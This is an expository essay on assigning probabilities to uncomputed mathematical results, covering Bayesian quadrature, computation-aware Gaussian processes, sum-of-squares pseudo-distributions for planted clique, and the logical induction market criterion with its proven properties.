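*A Bayesian Conjugate Gradient Method* (2018) dates probabilistic numerics to Larkin's work in 1972. A probabilistic numerical method starts with a prior over the unknown answer and conditions it on a finite amount of information about that answer. The simplest case is Bayesian quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve from the curve's height at a few points.

The area under the curve f(x) = 4/(1 + x²) between x = 0 and x = 1 is exactly pi. A reasoner might have the formula but not know this, and have time to work out the curve's height at only a few points.

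The reasoner begins with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Under it, the heights at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, fixed by a mean m(x) for each point and a covariance k(x, x′) for each pair of points. The height at 0 is plainly 4. A simple prior lets the curve wander from there like a random walk, with

m(x) = 4 and k(x, x′) = min(x, x′).

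The reasoner then works out that f(½) = 3.2 and f(1) = 2. An area is a limit of sums of heights, so it has a normal distribution too, and the usual rule for conditioning gives

mean = ∫ m(x) dx + zᵀK⁻¹(y − m),

variance = ∬ k(x, x′) dx dx′ − zᵀK⁻¹z.

Here y lists the heights, m lists their prior means, K holds the covariances between them, and z holds the covariance of each height with the area. With this prior, z is (⅜, ½), and zᵀK⁻¹, the weights on the two heights, comes to (½, ¼). So

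mean = 4 + ½ · (3.2 − 4) + ¼ · (2 − 4) = 3.1,

variance = ⅓ − (½ · ⅜ + ¼ · ½) = 1/48.

The standard deviation is about 0.14, and the reasoner gives a 76% probability that pi is greater than 3. Computing two more heights, at ¼ and ¾, moves the mean to 3.131, halves the standard deviation and raises that probability to 97%. The reasoner also gives each possible tenth decimal digit of pi a probability of almost exactly 10%, because the distribution is smooth and far wider than the tenth decimal place.

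The trapezium rule would also give the estimate of 3.1, but the Bayesian treatment adds an error bar. With this prior, the variance depends on where the reasoner evaluates the curve, not on the heights found there. The reasoner can therefore tell in advance how much another evaluation would narrow the belief, which is the kind of quantity required to solve a metalevel decision problem.

### What it means to know a formula

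A critic can object that nothing about f is unknown, because its formula is given and fixes the area at pi. The prior does not use the formula and treats f as an arbitrary curve that starts at 4.

Persi Diaconis answered this objection in *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988) by writing a complicated formula built from exponentials, cosines and a hyperbolic cosine, and asking what it means to know such a function. A reader can see that it is smooth, positive and below 20 between 0 and 1, but cannot see whether it always rises or has a single peak. Having the formula therefore does not mean knowing everything that follows from it, and Diaconis thought it natural to put a prior on what remains unknown.

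That is a good defence of having a distribution, but a weaker defence of the distribution above. A random walk has no slope anywhere, so the prior gives probability zero to all smooth curves, even though 4/(1 + x²) is clearly smooth. Ignoring this smoothness makes the reasoner far too cautious. After 100 equal steps, the standard deviation is 0.0029, while the estimate is off by only 0.000017. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) warn in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* that the posterior is a statement of uncertainty only if the prior and model are well calibrated.

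A better prior would include the curve's smoothness, and perhaps the fact that the curve always falls. But the designer has to omit some consequences of the formula, just as some links between logical nodes have to be omitted, because a prior that included every consequence would leave no uncertainty about the area.

### Separating missing data from missing computation

In the pi example, all the uncertainty is logical. Statisticians also use Gaussian processes to learn an unknown function from noisy measurements, where some of the uncertainty is empirical. Exact learning from n measurements means solving n linear equations, which takes around n³ operations by standard methods. With a million measurements, people approximate and usually report the result as if it were exact.

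Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022), showed how to include the error from stopping early. Let K be the covariance matrix of the measurements, noise included, and let k list their covariances with the function's value at some point, whose prior variance is v. After some number of steps, the computer has an approximation C to the inverse of K. The total variance then splits in two:

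v − kᵀCk = (v − kᵀK⁻¹k) + kᵀ(K⁻¹ − C)k.

The first term on the right is what would remain after a complete calculation, and only more data can reduce it. The second comes from the unfinished calculation, and more computing reduces it to zero.

Suppose a quantity has a prior variance of 1, and two instruments have measured it, each with a noise variance of 1. Using both readings would leave a variance of ⅓. If the computer has processed only the first reading, the variance is ½, of which ⅓ is empirical and ⅙ is logical. The logical part also depends on what the computer processes first. If it had processed the sum of the two readings first, the logical part would be zero after that step, because the sum contains all the information in the readings about the quantity.

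*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger and others, 2024) extended the method so that its running time grows linearly with the number of measurements, and applied it to 1.8 million of them. These models therefore separate empirical from logical uncertainty, which a standard Bayesian network cannot do.

### Chains of calculations

Large programs feed the output of one numerical method into another. *A Bayesian Conjugate Gradient Method* gives the example of climate models, which involve large systems of coupled differential equations. If every method in such a chain returns a distribution instead of a single number, the program can carry the uncertainty through to the final answer, and an engineer can see which step contributes most of it.

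A chain of methods can pass distributions along and still end with the wrong one. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) calls a method Bayesian if its output is what one would get by conditioning the prior on the information the method used. The paper turns a chain's flow chart into a graph by removing the methods and keeping arrows between the quantities they pass on. The prior is coherent for the chain (a narrower use of the word than obeying the probability axioms) if each quantity, given its parents in the graph, is independent of all other earlier quantities. A Bayesian network satisfies the same condition. The paper proves that a chain of Bayesian methods with such a prior is Bayesian as a whole.

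Dividing a calculation among programs can lose information, as with the area under 4/(1 + x²). Suppose one program estimates the left half from the heights at 0 and ½, a second estimates the right half from the heights at ½ and 1, and a third adds the results. Under the random-walk prior, the curve's path after ½ depends only on its height there, so the condition holds. Each half has a variance of 1/96, and the sum has the correct variance of 1/48. Now suppose the reasoner is certain instead that the curve is a parabola. Three heights determine a parabola, so a reasoner with all three would be certain that the area is 3.133. The first two programs have only two heights each, so they report wide error bars, and the third can't recover the missing information by adding their results.

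This result comes closer than anything in the standard models to a Bayesian network of uncomputed results. Its guarantee depends on a single prior over everything in the chain, which someone has to supply and which must fit the program's structure.

### Beliefs that agree pair by pair

A Gaussian process satisfies the axioms of probability but models only part of the problem. Another kind of limited reasoner might use all of the problem's rules without noticing that they conflict.

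Let A, B and C be three yes/no variables, and suppose a reasoner has been told that each pair differs. For A and B, the reasoner believes

P(A = yes, B = no) = ½ and P(A = no, B = yes) = ½,

and believes the same about the other two pairs. Each of these tables is a valid probability distribution. They also agree with one another, since each gives every variable a 50% chance of being "yes". But two of any three yes/no variables must match, so no joint distribution over all three fits the tables. A check on all three variables at once exposes this, because each of the eight combinations contains a matching pair and so has probability zero, while the eight probabilities should sum to 1.

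Beliefs like these are locally consistent, meaning that the probabilities agree on every small group of variables, but there may be no joint distribution over all the variables that matches them. A bookie could exploit the reasoner by selling three tickets for a dollar each, one for each pair of three variables. Each ticket pays a dollar if its pair differs, but at most two can pay. The bookie has to consider all three variables together to notice this opportunity.

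The tables do fit a joint "distribution" in which some probabilities are negative. It assigns −25% to each of the two combinations in which all three variables match, and 25% to each of the other six. The total is 100%, and the probabilities for every pair of variables are exactly those the reasoner believes.

In *A different type of pseudo* (2015), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak explained why a limited reasoner might need such objects. Suppose a long logical formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, and a reasoner who has not found it wants to give the seventh variable a 60% chance of being true. The reasoner can easily tell that each clause must hold, so each should have probability 1. In an ordinary distribution, every assignment with positive probability would then have to satisfy every clause. Only one assignment does, so the seventh variable's probability would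 have to be 0 or 1. To trust every clause and still be unsure of the answer, the reasoner has to give up the joint distribution.

### Belief propagation on a loop

A widely used algorithm already produces locally consistent beliefs. Belief propagation, which gives exact answers on networks with at most one path between any two nodes, works by passing messages along the links. The message from variable i to variable j summarises what the rest of the network on i's side implies about j:

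mᵢⱼ(xⱼ) ∝ Σₓᵢ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∏ₖ mₖᵢ(xᵢ),

where ψ is high for compatible values and low for incompatible ones, and k runs over the neighbours of i other than j. The belief about a variable is the product of the messages that reach it, rescaled to sum to 1.

In a network without loops, belief propagation delivers each piece of evidence to a variable once. Loops let a message return to where it started, and the algorithm then counts it as new evidence. People still use this "loopy" belief propagation because it is fast and often accurate. If the messages converge, the beliefs about each linked pair of variables agree with the beliefs about the individual variables, but there may be no joint distribution that fits them all.

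For A, B and C, ψ is 1 when two values differ and 0 when they are equal. If every message starts at 50% for "yes", none changes, and the algorithm returns exactly the three impossible tables. If every message starts at 60%, they all alternate between 60% and 40%, so the algorithm never converges.

The same failure occurs on problems of practical size. Barak describes random formulas with n variables and cn clauses, for which belief propagation correctly predicts roughly how many satisfying assignments there are when c is below about 3.86. Above that, its predictions become less accurate, and it can keep predicting many satisfying assignments until c reaches 4.667, even though the formulas stop being satisfiable at about 4.267.

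### Stronger checks

A more careful reasoner could keep a table for every group of three variables and require the tables to agree wherever the groups overlap. This is level 3 of the Sherali-Adams hierarchy, which Fleming, Kothari and Pitassi present in terms of locally consistent distributions in *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design*. Level r has a table for every group of r variables. If there are n variables in all, level n has a single table covering all of them, and the beliefs are an ordinary joint distribution. The computation required rises steeply with the level. With 100 variables, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

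Small tables can expose contradictions that span many variables. Suppose 101 yes-or-no variables form a ring and each must differ from the next. The contradiction doesn't show up in any pair of variables, but a reasoner can find it by considering three at a time. If the first variable is "yes", the second is "no" and the third is "yes". The reasoner can then forget the second, use the first and third to work out the fourth, and continue this way around the ring. The last variable comes out as "yes", although it must differ from the first.

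The sum-of-squares hierarchy adds a different kind of check. Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, so that the product AB is −1 whenever A and B differ. The reasoner who believes that every pair differs expects each of AB, BC and CA to be −1. The expected value of (A + B + C)² is then

1 + 1 + 1 + 2 · (−1 − 1 − 1) = −3,

and a square can't have a negative average. This check uses only beliefs about pairs, yet it finds a contradiction that comparing the pair tables could not.

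It does not find every contradiction. Suppose the reasoner believes that each pair differs with probability 70%. At most two of the three pairs can differ at once, so no joint distribution can give all three a probability above 66.7%. But the average of (A + B + C)² would be 0.6, which is not negative, and checks on squares of this kind detect the contradiction only when the probability is above 75%.

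A pseudo-distribution of degree d assigns an expected value to every polynomial of degree at most d. The assignment must be linear, give the constant 1 the value 1, satisfy the problem's constraints, and give every square a value of at least zero. With n variables, finding such an assignment or showing that none exists takes about n^O(d) steps.

The checks also form a proof system. Barak and Steurer's *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* illustrates it with the inequality ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2, which holds because (a − b)² is never negative. If a pseudo-distribution of degree d exists, no degree-d proof of this kind can show that the constraints contradict each other. For n yes/no variables, degree 2n is always enough to expose a contradiction, but a proof of that degree can be as long as a list of every possible assignment.

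Barak and Steurer interpret these values as the beliefs of a reasoner with limited time. In *Proofs, beliefs and algorithms through the lens of Sum of Squares* (2016), they describe an algorithm that starts with maximum uncertainty about which points in a network belong to a hidden group. The algorithm receives no new information about the network, but as it runs longer, its beliefs become consistent with stronger and stronger proofs until they settle on the right group.

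### The hidden clique

The main test of this reading is the planted clique problem. A clique is a set of members of a network who are all linked to each other. In the problem, someone links each pair of n members with probability ½, then picks k members at random and links all of them to each other. Another person sees the finished network and has to find those k members.

With 10,000 members, a purely random network almost certainly has no clique as large as 27, so anyone who could check every group could identify a planted clique of 50. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, explain that brute force works once the clique size k is somewhat above 2 log₂ n, but every known polynomial-time method needs k on the order of √n, which is 100 here. The best nearly linear-time method they list from earlier work is a form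 of belief propagation, which finds cliques of size about 0.61√n.

Someone who can't find the clique can still have sensible beliefs about it. Before any links are examined, the probability that member 17 belongs to the clique of 50 is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016) suggests updating this probability on simple features of the network. An ordinary member has about 5,000 links, with a standard deviation of 50, and a clique member has about 25 more. A clique member is about 2.4 times as likely as an ordinary member to have 5,100 links, so if member 17 has that many, the probability rises to 1.2%. Counting the triangles that contain member 17 would refine the estimate further. If members 17 and 27 have no link, the probability that both belong to the clique is zero.

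An unlimited reasoner would give every member a probability of 0 or 1, since the network almost always determines the clique. A lazy one could give everyone 0.5% and still be right on average. To pin down the beliefs in between, Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, require them to be right on average in a great many respects at once. Let x record who is in the clique, and let f be any low-degree polynomial in x and in the links of the network G. Writing Ẽ for the reasoner's expected value, they ask that

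average of Ẽ[f(G, x)] over random networks = average of f(G, x) over networks with a planted clique.

This one condition essentially determines the beliefs. Under it, the reasoner assigns members with many links a higher probability of belonging to the clique, and when it learns that a member does not belong, it lowers the probability for that member's neighbours.

The left side of the equation averages over networks in which nobody has planted anything. A limited reasoner can't tell the two kinds of network apart, so it has to hold the same sort of beliefs about both. Barak and colleagues proved that, for some constant c, with high probability a purely random network has a pseudo-distribution of degree d over cliques of size

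n^(1/2 − c·√(d/log n)).

For any fixed d this is close to √n when n is large. The beliefs satisfy every rule about cliques and pass every check of degree d, but they describe a clique that cannot exist. Barak compares them to a probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. Yudkowsky's reasoner was in a similar position when giving some probability to 123 × 456 being 56,086, but here a theorem specifies which contradictions the reasoner has the resources to detect.

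### Whether other efficient reasoners could do better

The theorem covers only one family of algorithms, so that family's beliefs are the best an efficient reasoner could hold only if no other fast method finds small planted cliques. In September 2026, Kunisky and Mao reported that nobody had found a polynomial-time method for cliques that grow more slowly than √n, and their own new algorithms improve only the constant in front of √n. They also noted that the sum-of-squares bound does not quite rule out the whole range below √n. Cryptographers still rely on the problem being hard. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) builds a public-key encryption scheme on this assumption and a second conjecture.

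No one has proved that the problem is hard for all algorithms. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP, since a fast method for every problem in NP would also find cliques. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) described P versus NP as still open on 3 December. Barak and colleagues point out that planted clique concerns typical networks rather than the worst ones, and that hardness of this kind is unlikely to follow even from a proof that P ≠ NP. They add that their theorem is formally about certifying that a random network has no large clique, which might be harder than finding a planted one.

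For another class of questions, the case is now much stronger. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that for certain systems of two-variable constraints, it is NP-hard to tell systems where almost all the constraints can be satisfied together from those where hardly any can. Barak and Steurer's survey explains that, if the conjecture is true, a simple method in the same family as sum-of-squares gives the best estimate any efficient algorithm can guarantee of how many constraints can be satisfied together. The survey also explored whether stronger sum-of-squares checks might refute the conjecture. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in September 2026, and Fortnow's (2026) catalogue of the model's results, in *OpenAI Math*, lists a version in Lean. So unless P = NP, no efficient reasoner can beat that simple method on the worst cases. This guarantee applies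 to estimates of a single quantity and doesn't settle what to believe about a typical problem or any one variable.

On some other problems, other efficient reasoners clearly do better than sum-of-squares. Suppose each constraint requires either an odd or an even number of three given variables to be true. With enough random constraints of this kind, no assignment satisfies many more than half of them. Barak and colleagues recount that Dima Grigoriev nevertheless constructed a pseudo-distribution that treats all of them as satisfied. A reasoner who relied only on sum-of-squares would therefore believe in a solution that doesn't exist. Yet the constraints are linear equations modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination exposes the contradiction in polynomial time.

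Elimination fails when there is random noise, and many researchers hoped that this was the only kind of exception. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured, roughly, that if low-degree polynomials can't distinguish a symmetric family of networks from random ones, then no efficient test can do so reliably once there is some noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of this for slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao built networks in which any small set of links looks exactly like independent coin tosses, but an algebraic test distinguishes them from random networks in about n² steps, even after a little noise is added. A reasoner who used this test would be almost certain whether a network was random, while one with the same amount of time but limited to low-degree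 statistics would have no evidence either way.

Although the result does not show that planted clique is easy, it means that a limit on running time alone does not determine what a reasoner should believe, and that we cannot in general assume every efficient reasoner shares the beliefs of a low-degree one. In 2016 Barak hoped only that sum-of-squares would play this role for some restricted set of problems, and wrote that a fuller theory of such probabilities had yet to be discovered.

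### Claims about every number

Both approaches assign definite probabilities to uncomputed results and specify how those probabilities should change as the reasoner computes more. But each needs a modeller to set up a particular problem first. Probabilistic numerics suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as areas and the solutions of equations, where one value gives information about nearby values. Sum-of-squares suits problems with a fixed list of variables and constraints that can be written as polynomials. The condition that determines the beliefs about a planted clique also needs a known distribution over networks, much as Horvitz and Klein's estimates needed a batch of similar logic problems.

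A pseudo-distribution over a fixed list of variables can represent the claim that every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes, with one yes/no variable for each even number. It cannot represent the claim for all even numbers, because that would take infinitely many variables. A modeller could add a single variable for the general claim, but no finite set of constraints would relate it to every case.

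A Gaussian process does somewhat better, because it is a distribution over whole functions and can give a probability to a function staying above zero everywhere. A modeller could treat the number of ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes as such a function, and estimate the probability that it never reaches zero. The model would learn only from the even numbers that someone had checked. A proof that the function never reaches zero is not a value of the function at any point, so the probability would stay below 1 until the modeller changed it by hand.

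## Logical induction

Logical induction assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including general claims, and revises those probabilities as it computes more. It does not need a modeller to set up each problem in advance.

Others had assigned probabilities to all logical sentences before 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues took their framework from Abram Demski, who in 2012 described a computable method whose probabilities become coherent if it runs forever. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and three colleagues defined a distribution with many attractive properties, but no program can approximate it. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, like some others, requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B.

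Logical induction is meant to produce reasonable probabilities for sentences before a proof is found. Requiring only that a reasoner eventually become certain of every theorem is too weak, because it could do so by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards. Its probabilities for open questions would never be useful.

### A market in sentences

The construction starts with a language whose sentences can describe computations, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. A slow process lists theorems in this language, adding a finite number each "day", or step of the procedure. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Later days can involve far more computing than earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to a database.

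Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at these prices.

A trader is a program that takes the day number and outputs an order, which is a formula that uses the prices up to and including that day's to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which always has the same truth value. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 55, the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ". It makes 2.25 cents whether φ is true or false, and its calculation doesn't depend on what φ means.

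The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order, because sentences can refer to their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth a dollar; otherwise χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the market can use that price.

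### Exploiting the market

Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a test for a reasoner with limited computing power, so logical induction allows bookies to win a bounded amount. It rules out only bookies who can compute their bets in polynomial time and win without bound while risking a bounded amount.

A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem listed by day n true. A plausible world may be mathematically impossible. For example, until the process has listed enough theorems of arithmetic, 123 × 456 is 56,086 in some plausible worlds.

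Let Tᵢ be a trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash that changes hands, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything it has done up to day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

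Traders can profit under this definition even if the sentences they trade are never proved or disproved. Suppose the process lists "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ has a proof. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each spends $5. At least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### A price that is too low

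Claims about the digits of pi show how the criterion forces prices to move, but "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is too easy a claim for day n, because a polynomial-time trader can calculate the digit by then. The claim's price on day n would therefore have to approach 0 or 1, depending on the digit, rather than 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out in full. The claims are still short, because each can specify how to calculate the position without stating it.

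Suppose the market always prices the latest of these claims at 5 cents, while about a tenth of them are true and no efficient method can predict which. A trader that buys a share in each of 1,000 claims pays $50 and collects about $100. After 10,000 claims it is about $500 ahead, and its gain grows without limit. If the price were always 15 cents, a trader could sell 1,000 shares for $150 and pay out about $100. Any recurring gap gives some trader an unlimited profit, so the prices must approach 10 cents.

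The trader also has to limit its risk. Each claim takes vastly longer to settle than the one before, so a trader that bought a share every day would accumulate unsettled shares. With 10,000 of them it could lose $500, because all of those claims are false in some plausible world. Its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and waits for the list of theorems to settle old claims before it buys more.

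This waiting is harmless in the mathematics, which allows infinitely many days. But no physical computer could reach the fourth claim's digit by calculating pi, so the example illustrates the theorem and is not a practical trading strategy.

### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the logical induction criterion for any computable process that lists theorems. Their algorithm has three parts.

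One part finds prices at which a given trader gains nothing. This is easy if the trader cares about a single sentence and orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, since it orders nothing at 60 cents. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Consider the rule

new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices,

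with any result above 1 cut to 1 and any result below 0 raised to 0. The rule raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule moves each point to another point of the cube. Because the trader's formula is continuous, so is the rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous rule of this kind always leaves at least one point where it is.

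At that point, the trader either orders no shares in a sentence, buys them at a full dollar, or sells them for nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The theorem does not give the prices, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions in turn until it finds prices at which the trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total less than a dollar over all days.

Another part limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. It scales down each day's order so that the trader's net worth cannot fall below −b in any plausible world. A trader that would never have lost that much trades exactly as before.

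The last part pools all the traders into one. A program can list every polynomial-time trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that runs over its limit. On day n the pool includes the first n traders on this list. It includes each of them with every whole-dollar budget, and gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the whole pool can lose is then

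Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = 2 dollars.

If any trader exploited the market, it would also do so with some large enough budget. The pool would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would exploit the market too. But each day the algorithm picks prices at which the pool gains almost nothing, so no trader exploits the market.

Traders within the pool can still bet against each other. Suppose that at price p, one trader orders 2(0.9 − p) shares of a sentence and another orders 0.3 − p. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the pool orders nothing. This price is a weighted average of the traders' estimates, 90% and 30%, with twice as much weight on the first because it bets twice as heavily.

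The list of theorems affects prices only through the traders' budgets. When the process lists φ, worlds in which φ is false stop being plausible. Traders that sold φ have then lost money in every remaining world, so the algorithm shrinks or stops their orders, while traders that bought φ have more to bet with. Traders can also search for proofs themselves. In a shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues conceded that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

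The design resembles older methods that combine predictions from many experts, such as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which also underlies AIXI. Unlike an expert, a trader doesn't have to predict anything. It can look at the combined prices and correct one mistake in them, as the trader that buys and sells φ and "not not φ" does.

### What every logical inductor learns

The theorems about logical inductors hold for any prices that meet the criterion, whatever algorithm produced them, provided the axioms are consistent. Most concern the price on day n of φₙ, the nth sentence in a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down in polynomial time. A sentence may be quick to write down even when proving or disproving it is very slow.

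**Coherence in the limit.** The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when it was low and sell it when it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle. The limiting prices are also coherent. For example, if the price of a theorem converged to 90 cents, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear on the list and then make 10 cents a day by buying it.

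**Provable patterns.** If every sentence on the list is a theorem, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves that it outputs one of the three for that input, but the run might take until day 2ⁿ. For large enough n, the reasoner is nearly certain of the claim about input n by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

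Checking one sentence a day is an arbitrary choice. If a program lists two theorems a day, or n² on day n, a logical inductor still eventually assigns each new theorem a probability close to 1 by the day it is listed.

**Relationships between claims.** The reasoner may be unable to predict whether the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 for a given input. But the sum of the three possibilities' prices on day n must approach 1 as n grows, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together. The same holds for any linear relationship that a polynomial-time program can list. For example, if exactly three claims in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even while the reasoner cannot tell which three are true. The reasoner's beliefs at finite times are therefore coherent in a weakened sense.

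**Pseudorandom frequencies.** Suppose a fraction p of the sentences φ₁, φ₂, … are true, and no rule that a trader could efficiently apply to the prices so far picks out an infinite subset with a different fraction of true sentences. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches p. The price of a sentence like "the nth digit of pi is 7" approaches 10% in this way only if the digits are unpredictable in this sense, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume.

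A stronger version of the theorem covers claims that come in clusters. For example, the first claim might depend on whether one distant digit of pi is even, the next ten on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on, so that the claims in each cluster are all true or all false. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should give each claim 50%, and a logical inductor does so, although it may then appear badly calibrated for a billion claims in a row. But if it gives infinitely many claims on a list about 80%, and the share of those that are true approaches a fixed value, that value is about 80%.

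If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its final price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader with a dollar could buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than the dollar, but its number of shares would grow without limit. No proof ever rules the sentence out, so there is always a plausible world in which all those shares pay.

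The final prices of such sentences also let a logical inductor handle empirical uncertainty. A modeller can add symbols that do not appear in the axioms to the language, and use them to stand for observations such as the bits from a camera. The final probability of any finite string of bits is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives it.

**Conditional probabilities.** A reasoner can divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ to get a probability for φ given ψ. Early on, this ratio may exceed 100%, as when prices of 12 cents and 1 cent give 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 100% and prove that the resulting sequence of prices is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. One can therefore build a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by starting with one that has no axioms of arithmetic and conditioning on those axioms.

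Sentences can describe the market's own prices, which are its beliefs, because a program computes those prices. If the price of φₙ on day n is clearly between two values, the price on that day of the sentence stating this approaches 1 as n grows. The theorem holds even for paradoxical sentences, such as one stating that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy this sentence if its price were clearly below 80 cents, because it would be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above, because it would be false. As n grows, the price therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

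The price of φₙ on day n approaches the price that the reasoner expects to give φₙ on a later day, as long as the later day's number is not too hard to calculate. The reasoner therefore does not expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Its current probability for φₙ, conditional on later giving φₙ more than 95%, is roughly 95% or more. The theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one because a reasoner should not trust its future self about a sentence stating that this trust is misplaced.

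**Consistency and halting.** Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The reasoner becomes nearly certain, by day n, that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. If all the programs on a list halt, the reasoner learns that they will. If none of them halts, it learns not to expect the nth program to halt within f(n) steps, even when the axioms cannot prove that the program runs forever.

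### Seventeen requirements

Researchers had not agreed on a definition of good reasoning about logic, so they had proposed properties that such reasoning should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of these properties and assessed their own theory against them.

| | A good reasoner should | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have probabilities that a program can compute | Yes |
| 2 | Approach coherent beliefs | Yes |
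| 3 | Be roughly coherent in the meantime | Yes, for patterns a fast program can list |
| 4 | Match the frequency of similar claims when it knows nothing better | Yes, if no efficient rule predicts them better |
| 5 | Be well calibrated | Yes, where frequencies settle down |
| 6 | Avoid certainty without proof | Yes, in the limit |
| 7 | Give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes, in the limit |
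| 8 | Predict observations as well as Solomonoff's ideal | Yes, in the limit, up to a constant factor |
| 9 | Have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Know what it believes | Yes, with shrinking errors |
| 11 | Trust its future beliefs | Yes, with shrinking errors |
| 12 | Be safe from Dutch books in practice | Yes, by definition |
| 13 | Become certain of a general claim as it sees every instance | No, since 1, 2 and 13 conflict |
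| 14 | Run efficiently | No |
| 15 | Direct its thinking to the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Give sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Unclear |
| 17 | Count old evidence in favour of a new theory | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to meet requirements 1 and 12, and proved that 2 to 11 follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic, much as the single requirement of avoiding Dutch books supports probability theory. It is good evidence, because the requirements come from several authors and have little obvious connection to trading. But "yes" in the table often means only that the errors vanish eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether that is enough.

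Requirement 15 is the metalevel decision problem. Someone who wants a probability for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on it. The algorithm admits more traders each day and prices whatever they trade. An agent that chooses its computations might consult a logical inductor to find which facts are likely to be related to a question, but Garrabrant and colleagues offered this only as speculation.

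The example for requirement 16 is again Fermat's Last Theorem. If the theorem were false, elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind would exist. Before a proof appears, a logical inductor must hold beliefs that allow for the theorem being false, and these may well be sensible. But a refuted supposition ends up with probability zero, and none of the theorems about logical inductors guarantees reasonable beliefs conditional on it. Functional decision theory needs such beliefs, so logical induction does not supply the missing rule for that theory's counterfactuals.

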